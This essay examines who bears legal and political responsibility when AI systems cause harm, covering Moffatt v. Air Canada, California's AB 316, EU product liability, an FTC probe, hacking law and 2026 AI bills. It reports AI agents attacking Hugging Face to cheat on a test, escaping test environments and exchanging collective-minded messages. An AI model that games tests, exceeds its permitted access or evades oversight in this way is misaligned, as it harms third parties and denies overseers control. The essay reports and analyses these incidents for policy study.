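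With AI, a particular victim more often bears the loss, but the law can make someone else pay without finding a culprit. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrongs, as when an employer pays for harm that an employee causes at work. Strict liability makes a party pay for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he makes the legal problem look worse than it is. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher thinks that these two rules, or a social insurance fund, could ensure that people harmed by robots are compensated.

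People can also accept responsibility in advance. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior officer could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon did. The same year, Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself.

Danaher discusses a related proposal to treat a technology company's senior managers like military commanders who answer for their troops. As a warning, he cites Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed in 1946 for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Danaher also worries that a strict rule could discourage useful inventions and be hard to apply to a loose network of developers with nobody in charge. These are better objections to punishing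 managers than to Volvo's promise, which could cost the company money but would not make anyone a criminal.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?*, thinks the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes, and that the harder cases begin when delegation turns into a loss of control. The hotel's cancelled booking is an ordinary case of delegation, but the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got around the barriers between them, looks more like a loss of control.

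Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, is more pessimistic, and writes that nobody can yet say who is liable when an agent breaks into a company without instructions from a human. The question does seem unsettled, but that doesn't mean nobody is liable.

As incidents accumulate, companies will also find it harder to claim that they were surprised. Chesterman notes that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" in its own review. A developer with such a warning can foresee similar break-ins, even if it cannot say when they will happen or whom they will affect.

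Matthias does not seem to want companies to use his argument as an excuse. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### The retribution gap

Compensation may not satisfy everyone. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer and did not think fining the banks was enough. He thinks robots will often leave people without a suitable target for this desire, a mismatch he calls a "retribution gap". People who are harmed tend to look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and robots will cause more harm as they do more work. But a robot probably lacks the beliefs and intentions that would make it deserve punishment, and its makers may have neither intended the harm nor ignored an obvious risk of it.

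He says only that punishing makers will become harder to justify as robots act more independently, not that makers never deserve it. Large projects add to the difficulty. If 200 engineers each made a small contribution to a system that kills someone, each may deserve only a little blame, and even the total may not seem proportionate to a death.

An obvious reply is that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody has escaped a punishment they deserve, so it is unclear what is missing. Danaher accepts this as far as justice is concerned, but he worries about what people will do when the law cannot satisfy their desire to punish. They may lose confidence in the courts or punish the wrong party.

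The Uber crash in Tempe may be an example, since only the safety driver faced criminal penalties. Later in 2018, the *New York Times* reported that people in nearby Chandler had thrown rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to Waymo, a different company, and the attackers had various motives, so the attacks shouldn't be read as simple revenge for the crash.

People might instead take out their anger on the machine, like Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in the British comedy *Fawlty Towers*, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher thinks punishing a robot might relieve people's feelings but would not be just. He also warns that manufacturers could design robots to attract blame in order to avoid it themselves.

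This is close to what critics of "rogue AI" language fear, but the experiments on blame suggest that blaming the AI would be an unreliable defence. People viewed the investment firm whose algorithm was called Charles less favourably than the firm whose algorithm had no name. A company might do better to say that nobody was at fault, because an angry customer would then have no human or machine to punish.

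### Air Canada's chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is probably the best-known decision on whether a company can disown what its AI tells a customer. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. The airline refused, because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

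An Air Canada employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still would not pay. It told the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's interpretation of an argument that Air Canada had barely explained, but it is often attributed to the airline itself, as in a BBC article quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill about AI defences.

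Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline had a duty to take reasonable care that the information on its site was accurate, and it had not done so. Treating the chatbot as a representative would probably not have helped Air Canada either, because companies are normally responsible for what their representatives tell customers on their behalf. The airline needed to make the much stronger claim that the chatbot was independent enough to be responsible for itself.

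Air Canada also tried to blame the customer, arguing that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following a link in the chatbot's answer. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The Air Canada chatbot case is a weak precedent, partly because a small claims decision does not bind other courts. According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), an employee represented the airline, which apparently gave the tribunal no evidence about who had designed the chatbot. The airline also relied on contract terms without submitting them. A better-prepared defendant could have made a more serious argument, such as that the chatbot's supplier had hidden a fault.

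Moffatt's victory also came almost 15 months after the first request for a refund. Many customers would have given up sooner, so a bad legal argument can still save a company money. It is hard to know how often this happens, because people who give up do not appear in law reports.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred this kind of argument. It applies when a plaintiff sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the defendant "may not assert" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

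A careless person is generally liable only for harm that the carelessness caused, and an independent event can sometimes break the causal link. For example, a garage that fits faulty brakes is not liable if a falling tree crushes the car before anyone uses them. The concern was that a developer might try to present its AI's decision as a similar event.

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on software for self-driving cars. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up and injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the company cannot escape liability by saying that the software decided to accelerate. The pedestrian still has to show that the company's design or testing was at fault.

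AB 316 was mostly a precaution. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence, and the only attempt it described was Air Canada's. According to the legislature's later analysis, nobody had tested the defence in law. Companies sued over AI had relied on other arguments, such as free speech or a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. But the law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had attempted the defence, though if they had, it does not seem to have helped them.

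Supporters thought it was unwise to wait for the courts. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, one of the sponsors, pointed out that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner shop. Even if every judge eventually rejected the autonomy defence, arguing about it could delay payments for years.

TechNet, an industry group, feared that the bill would in practice make companies strictly liable, because it seemed to rule out arguments about foreseeability and mistakes by users. The final text addresses this by letting a defendant make any other affirmative defence, including with evidence about causation or foreseeability, and offer evidence that another person or entity was at fault. The Children's Advocacy Institute later told the governor that the Senate's amendments had removed the opposition.

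These exceptions leave room for the second version of the excuse. If the hotel were in California, it could not tell a court that its booking system had cancelled the stay on its own, but it could still say that nobody could have foreseen that the system would read "I'm arriving on Saturday" as a request to cancel. That is close to Matthias's argument. Judges will have to decide whether a company is offering real evidence about what it could have known or repeating the banned defence in other words.

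The hotel could also say that the guest's message was unclear. AB 316 therefore does nothing about blame leakage, in which blame moves from the AI to its user or victim, and might encourage it by leaving a company fewer others to blame.

### Could the AI itself be made to pay?

Lawmakers could also have closed the gap by making the machine legally responsible. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways to deal with harm caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause.

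The idea of an electronic person has a precedent in the corporation, a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and pay damages without anyone having to believe it has feelings. An electronic person might have had its own insurance or assets, from which victims could collect without first working out which engineer had made a mistake.

But somebody would have to supply the money. If the hotel's booking system were a legal person with €100 to its name, the guest could win her case and recover only €100 of her €600. The hotel could keep the benefits of the system and leave the system liable for the losses. Companies can already do something similar by putting risky work into a subsidiary with few assets, and electronic persons would have given them another way to do it.

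In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the proposal. They thought it relied on an exaggerated view of what robots could do. They also argued that a robot could not sensibly have the legal status of a human, which would include rights to dignity and fair pay, or that of a company, which presupposes people who direct it.

The European Commission never proposed giving AI systems legal status as "electronic persons". Its expert group on liability concluded in 2019 that this was unnecessary, because existing people and organisations could be held responsible for the harm AI caused. The European Parliament accepted in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

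Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and elements of the environment, and North Dakota followed in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognise AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from marrying or owning property, and make humans responsible for the harm the systems cause.

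These laws probably have little effect on who pays at present, since American courts were not treating AI systems as people anyway. They prevent a company from arguing that its AI should be a defendant, but not from arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, because an accident can be unforeseeable whether or not the AI is a legal person.

### Liability for products that learn

The European Union answers Matthias more directly. Member states must put its revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

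Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer of Matthias's lift could therefore not escape liability simply by showing that the lift had changed its own settings. A manufacturer also cannot usually escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if a software update under its control caused the defect.

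The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds most of the evidence. A court can order the company to disclose relevant material, and will presume the product was defective if the company doesn't. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows this is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

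A version of the responsibility gap survives as a defence. A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is much harder than saying that the company itself was surprised, since the test is what anyone could have known. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances.

The directive would not help in most of the incidents that made "rogue AI" a familiar phrase. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses or for property and data that they use only for their work. The hotel's guest would have to rely on her contract. PocketOS and Hugging Face could not use the directive because they are companies. The Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help people who sue over carelessness with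 AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims depend mostly on each country's own law.

Colorado has taken a narrower approach in a 2026 law that replaced its earlier AI Act. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, it covers claims under the state's discrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. The law divides fault between the system's developers and deployers according to each one's responsibility, and assigns none to the system itself. If a biased hiring tool rejects an applicant, a court might find its developer 60% at fault for how it built the tool and the employer 40% at fault for how it used it.

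This rule addresses whether the developer or the deployer should answer for a failure, a dispute that "the AI did it" tends to hide. But each company still has a reason to blame the other, and the rejected applicant may have to deal with both before she is paid in full.

### The FTC and the people behind the tool

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), complained about humanising language and compared AI agents to tools. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he also argued that this was not the time for new laws, because existing consumer protection and product liability law should be tried first. Ferguson added that if those laws proved inadequate, Congress should not listen only to the established AI companies about how to regulate them.

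Ferguson's comparison works best when a company has told an agent to do the harmful thing. In many of the 2026 incidents, nobody seems to have done so. OpenAI gave its agents a test, and they chose to attack Hugging Face to cheat on it. Ferguson may still be right that the company should answer for what they did, but the better reason is that it chose the test, the agents' access and the safeguards, not that the agents followed orders.

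Ferguson has not always favoured pursuing AI developers. In 2024, when he was a commissioner, he and Melissa Holyoak dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the law required proof of substantial harm that consumers could not avoid, and that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool went beyond the agency's powers and would discourage innovation. By the end of 2025, under his leadership, the FTC had cancelled its order against Rytr.

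Ferguson's two positions are compatible. In the Rytr case, any deception would have come from customers who published fake reviews, and he thought the FTC had not shown enough harm. In the Hugging Face case, the developer was running the agents itself, and the agents had already broken into another company's systems. He seems to hold developers responsible for what they do with their own AI, but to be much more reluctant to do so when somebody else uses it. This distinction would do little to protect a deployer such as the hotel, since it uses the system itself.

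On 30 September, news broke that the FTC had opened an industry-wide investigation. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that it covers Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and that the agency plans to seek information and testimony from executives. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC is looking at controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data, and incidents in which agents acted outside their test environments. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the news came one day after technology leaders signed a voluntary agreement on AI at the White House. The FTC may be able to act against companies that break such public promises.

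The investigation is evidence against the fourth premise, because it began while newspapers were running many stories about rogue agents and it is directed at organisations. But an investigation is not a penalty, and by early December the FTC did not appear to have announced any result.

The FTC's main legal power suits these cases fairly well. The agency can act against a practice that causes consumers substantial harm if they could not reasonably have avoided the harm and the benefits do not outweigh it. It does not have to show that the company intended harm, so "the agent did it on its own" is a weak defence. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general rule. It also has to connect the conduct to consumers, which may be difficult if the direct victim of a break-in is another business.

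To use this power, the agency will need to know what happened. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", meaning that records can show who gave an agent its task, what it was allowed to do and what limits applied. Zweifel-Keegan thinks companies will need detailed logs to satisfy the FTC. Without such records, it is very hard to disprove a company's claim that its agent acted alone.

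### Hacking laws and the problem of intent

Criminal law is more favourable to the excuse that an AI acted on its own, because hacking laws depend on what a person intended, as Paul Ohm told the Senate subcommittee. The hearing, whose title began with "Rogue AI", took place in the same week as the news of the FTC investigation.

An early case under the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, shows that people can be convicted even if they did not intend the damage their program caused. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It spread much faster than he had planned and crashed machines across the country. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers that he had no right to use.

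Losing control of a program is no defence for someone who designed it to break in. If a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a bank's computers and it uses a method he had never heard of, he still intended the break-in. By contrast, a developer running a security test may want its agents to attack only a practice target. If they attack a real company instead, there may be no person who intended that access, although a person who did the same thing would clearly have committed a crime.

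Careless developers are hard to hold liable under this law, even in a civil case. A victim of hacking can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the Act excludes claims for the negligent design of software. A company in Hugging Face's position could try an ordinary negligence claim instead, but courts in many US states restrict such claims when the only loss is financial.

Proof that a company knew what was likely to happen would strengthen a case against it. If its agents had broken out of the same test environment three times and the company ran the test again without changes, a jury might think it was reckless. But prosecutors would still have to find a law that requires only recklessness, rather than intent to break in. Congress could write one, for example by making it an offence to release an agent while ignoring a known risk that it would enter other people's computers.

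Intent also matters outside hacking. A plaintiff who alleges deliberate discrimination has to show a discriminatory motive, and participants in the AeonTech experiment were less willing to find the firm liable when an algorithm had rejected the women. Punitive damages, which made up most of what the jury in *Benavides* awarded against Tesla, generally require malice or a conscious disregard for safety. A company that persuades a jury it didn't expect its AI's behaviour could still have to compensate the victim but avoid punitive damages.

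The fourth premise is therefore weak for refunds and compensation, and stronger for punishment. Even for punishment, calling the AI a villain may make very little difference. A prosecutor who cannot prove that anyone at a company intended a break-in would have the same problem if newspapers described the AI agents as tools.

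## Do the labels change what governments act on?

After an AI incident, lawmakers can ask what is wrong with the system or what the organisation behind it did. The fifth premise of the blame-shifting argument is that hero and villain labels push them towards the first question. If this is true, the labels do some of their damage long before anyone goes to court. The hotel's guest might have weak rights because legislators spent their time on machines that could overthrow governments and never addressed booking software.

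### What counts as a distortion

Labels distort a government's priorities when it focuses on a harm because of the label, rather than because of the harm's size, its likelihood or whether it can be reduced at a reasonable cost. Suppose one hotel's "rogue" AI booking agent cancels a €600 stay and makes the evening news. Another hotel's ordinary billing software overcharges 5,000 guests by €20 each, and nobody reports it. If a consumer regulator spends its year on the first hotel because that story has a villain, the label has led it to put a €600 loss ahead of losses totalling €100,000.

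The regulator may have a better reason, though. If thousands of hotels are about to install the same agent, the cancelled stay is an early warning. An outsider who only counts investigations can't tell whether the regulator was reacting to news coverage or trying to prevent future harm.

With AI, the forecasts differ enormously. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 400 million lives, while a one-in-a-billion chance is an expected loss of eight. Someone who accepts the higher estimate will think Congress has barely started, someone who accepts the lower one will think even a single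 hearing is too many, and each will see the other's priorities as distorted.

### The complaints about villains and heroes

People were criticising the portrayal of AI as a villain before the rogue agents of 2026. Hoes and Gilardi write that critics usually say talk of speculative catastrophes draws attention away from demonstrable harms, and that this suits technology companies. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued along similar lines in *Scientific American* that year.

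*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social, economic and environmental harms. Casting AI as a villain could make this worse, because a scheming machine is easier to picture than thousands of credit scores that are slightly too low. A legislator who pictures such a machine may write rules about what AI could become and think those rules are enough.

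*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, appeals to the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By this principle, lawmakers who spend time on an unlikely catastrophe are right to respond to the size of the harm, but the principle does not determine how much time they should spend.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and disputes the causal ones. Critics say that talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about existential risk. Companies' own communications also show strong concern about immediate harms, since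 those harms can damage their brands. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

The contrast between present harms and a future doomsday also holds up less well than it once did. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a story with an AI villain can now describe something that has already happened.

Critics argue that casting AI as a hero makes regulation look like sabotage. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the Program for Public Consultation, reports that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended against government regulation on the grounds that it would impede American dominance in AI. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, found a similar pattern in the European Union's AI Continent strategy, which mentions citizens six times, always to say that they need education or training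 to use AI well. The strategy treats the public as future users of a beneficial technology, which makes protecting them seem less necessary.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI thinks that terms such as "critical strategic asset", "our creation" and "agent" each direct policymakers to different aspects of the technology, though none is strictly right or wrong. A government that sees AI as a strategic asset might protect it from foreign rivals, while one that sees it as an agent might supervise it. Maas's own review, the Institute's *AI is Like…*, describes five stages at which metaphors can have an influence, beginning with innovation itself. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) gives a reason to expect a large influence in this field: AI is new, changes quickly and puzzles even experts.

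These arguments are plausible, but they don't show whether the labels cause the policies. A government that wants light rules for economic reasons will find heroic language convenient, but it might have chosen the same rules without it. Research on the wording of laws doesn't yet resolve this. The abstract of *Human like or a tool?* (Reed, 2025) describes a plan to compare human-like and tool metaphors in the EU's AI Act and a US law of 2020, but reports no findings.

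### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other fears?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

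Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

If the distraction claim were correct, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the p-values below include a correction for this.

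| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven ratings fell, and that drop, which was close to statistically significant, did not reappear in the larger third study. The only clearly significant change was a rise, which suggests that one fear may increase another, but this result also weakened in the third study. Participants in that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

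This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed supply of worry. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a congressional committee has limited days for hearings, while a survey respondent can rate every harm highly. The second study also asked about support for AI policies, but Hoes and Gilardi's test of the distraction claim relies on the ratings of harm. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes rightly concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones.

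The headlines also differed in their subject, and the experiments did not compare a description of a "rogue" AI with a plainer description of the same AI. Either a villain label or a warning about extinction could have an effect that the other does not.

People who take existential risk seriously have made a similar case. *Attention on existential risk from AI* argues that this concern has probably not drawn attention away from current harms, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites Hoes and Gilardi's result as support for the general view in its title. A campaign in September 2026 fits this view. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to the US Senate about the summer's incidents. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Common Sense Media signed it alongside groups best known for warning of catastrophe, such as the Future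 of Life Institute.

The letter cast AI models as villains, describing them as "escaping human oversight and even committing cybersecurity crimes". Yet the campaigners demanded that the government set binding safety standards for companies and make independent audits compulsory. Their priorities do give the critics some support. They listed extra protections for children who use chatbots among measures that deserve attention, but left them out of their minimum requirements, putting the risks of the most advanced models first.

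Warnings of catastrophe may not be a very effective way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the strongest. A politician looking for votes therefore has a reason to talk about present harms, although officials and their advisers may respond to different arguments.

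### Which risks the news covers

If villain stories dominated the news, lawmakers might neglect other harms even if their voters did not. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos examined English-language news from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find 36,793 descriptions of AI harms in 12,385 articles and sort them into seven kinds of risk. For three of these kinds, this table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each one. An article could count under more than one kind.

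| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Stories about dangerous AI systems belong to a fourth category, on safety, failures and limitations. Its share of articles was highest in Israel, at 21.4%, and was 20.0% in the United States. These figures overstate how often articles cast AI as a villain, because the category also includes stories about systems that are merely unreliable. In this period, journalists more often wrote about people misusing AI and about its effects on work, inequality and the environment. The agent incidents of 2026 may have changed this.

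Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning. Right-wing outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental risks in 25.7% of their articles, compared with 36.7% for left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets more often mentioned malicious use (43.1% against 36.2%) and discrimination (36.1% against 24.9%). The two sides often meant different things by these risks. Right-wing outlets complained that the government was making AI "woke", while left-wing outlets warned that AI could spread far-right propaganda. On safety, right-wing outlets focused on mass harm and extinction, while left-wing outlets wrote about weak safeguards and unreliable answers.

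Differences between countries may partly reflect differences in the harms themselves. That is a weaker explanation for differences between newspapers in the same country, so political leaning probably affects which risks their readers hear about. This is a kind of distortion, but it follows party politics rather than hero or villain labels. The sample is also uneven, with only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles coming from outlets with a right-wing bias, and it includes only articles that were free to read.

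### Labels and support for regulation

A direct test of the fifth premise would randomly assign people to read about the same AI incident in humanising or plain language, then ask which laws they want. Hou and colleagues, who found that such wording made no clear difference to whom people held responsible, also asked two questions closer to policy: whether humans could lose control of AI and whether safety testing works. When they combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect of humanising language on either answer. For language models alone, the evidence about loss of control was inconclusive. Even the articles about catastrophe did not clearly increase people's fear of losing control, though few people read them.

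Other studies link people's image of AI with their attitudes, but do not show that one causes the other. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng and Niederhoffer, 2025) identified 20 common metaphors for AI in more than 12,000 responses collected from Americans over a year. The metaphors, together with how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. The researchers did not measure support for regulation.

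*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that Americans who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of slowing its development and banning advanced systems, while those who trusted AI companies were less supportive. One of the proposals was a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. People who fear an AI system may therefore want rules that would cost its makers a great deal.

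The complaint about heroes has better experimental support. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology. But the messages praised AI's effects and did not describe AI as a heroic character. Lower support for regulation is also not always a distortion, because people who learn that a technology does less damage than they thought may reasonably want fewer rules for it.

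Public support for AI regulation is already high. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People generally put safety ahead of innovation and preferred public rules to self-regulation by companies. The researchers conclude that governments' current approaches often don't match these preferences. If casting AI as a hero does lead to light regulation, it probably does so by persuading officials rather than voters.

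Public support for government oversight also depends on how the policy is described. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely US voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found support ranging from 59% to 78% across different descriptions. National-security testing of the most capable models got the least support. A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems had 86% support, with little difference between the parties.

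No pollster seems to have asked Americans who should be held responsible for the agent incidents of 2026. Such a poll could show whether people who read about "rogue" agents want Congress to act against the developer, the deployer or AI in general.

### Washington in the autumn of 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September, comes closest to what the fifth premise predicts. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. The system must either match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

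According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also covers any system with one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research or to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do and not for harm they have done. By the sponsors' own description, it would already outlaw models from the leading companies. The bill would treat careful and careless developers alike, because the ban depends on a system's abilities and not on how well the company controls them.

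The bill's sponsors cast both AI systems and the people and companies behind them as villains. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged, such as "We should obey collective". It also attacks "AI oligarchs" and accuses OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic of failing to back up promises to halt development if their systems became too dangerous. The bill's penalties apply to people and companies. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the authorities dissolve them. Reason points out that reckless violations would also be crimes, so a developer could not escape punishment because it had intended no harm, as it might under current hacking law.

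Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies supported it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) welcomed the idea of an AI agency and was open to a temporary pause, but thought a permanent ban went too far.

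The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

This draft doesn't fully fit either side of the argument about "rogue". It is based on a premise shared by the word's defenders, that models do things their developers did not intend, but under the draft this is a reason to hold the developer liable. Hugging Face would presumably not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack.

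Hashim and colleagues compare the draft with two other bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version from July, which set duties, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to the developer's size. It was meant to replace differing state rules with national standards. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its original co-sponsors, has since produced a revised version. As of December, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

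The White House chose a voluntary agreement, which technology companies signed on 29 September and the administration calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord's name is itself a grand label. The law firm Arnold & Porter said in November that an executive order issued on the day of the signing told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI, without changing the legal definition.

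| Measure | What brings it into play | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The system's abilities | Forbid anyone to build, possess, fund or deploy the system | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Advanced models, and harm they do to third parties | Make developers liable and put evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | The release of an advanced model | Require federal approval first | Bill |
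| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The developer's size | Require audits, incident reports and risk assessments | Bill, since revised |
| White House accord | The company's signature | Commit companies to safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary |

The accord deals most directly with organisations, but it is the weakest of the five because it depends on companies' consent. The Ban Act deals most directly with the system, yet it threatens companies with the harshest penalties. So critics who want lawmakers to concentrate on organisations also need to ask what those organisations would have to do and what would happen if they refused.

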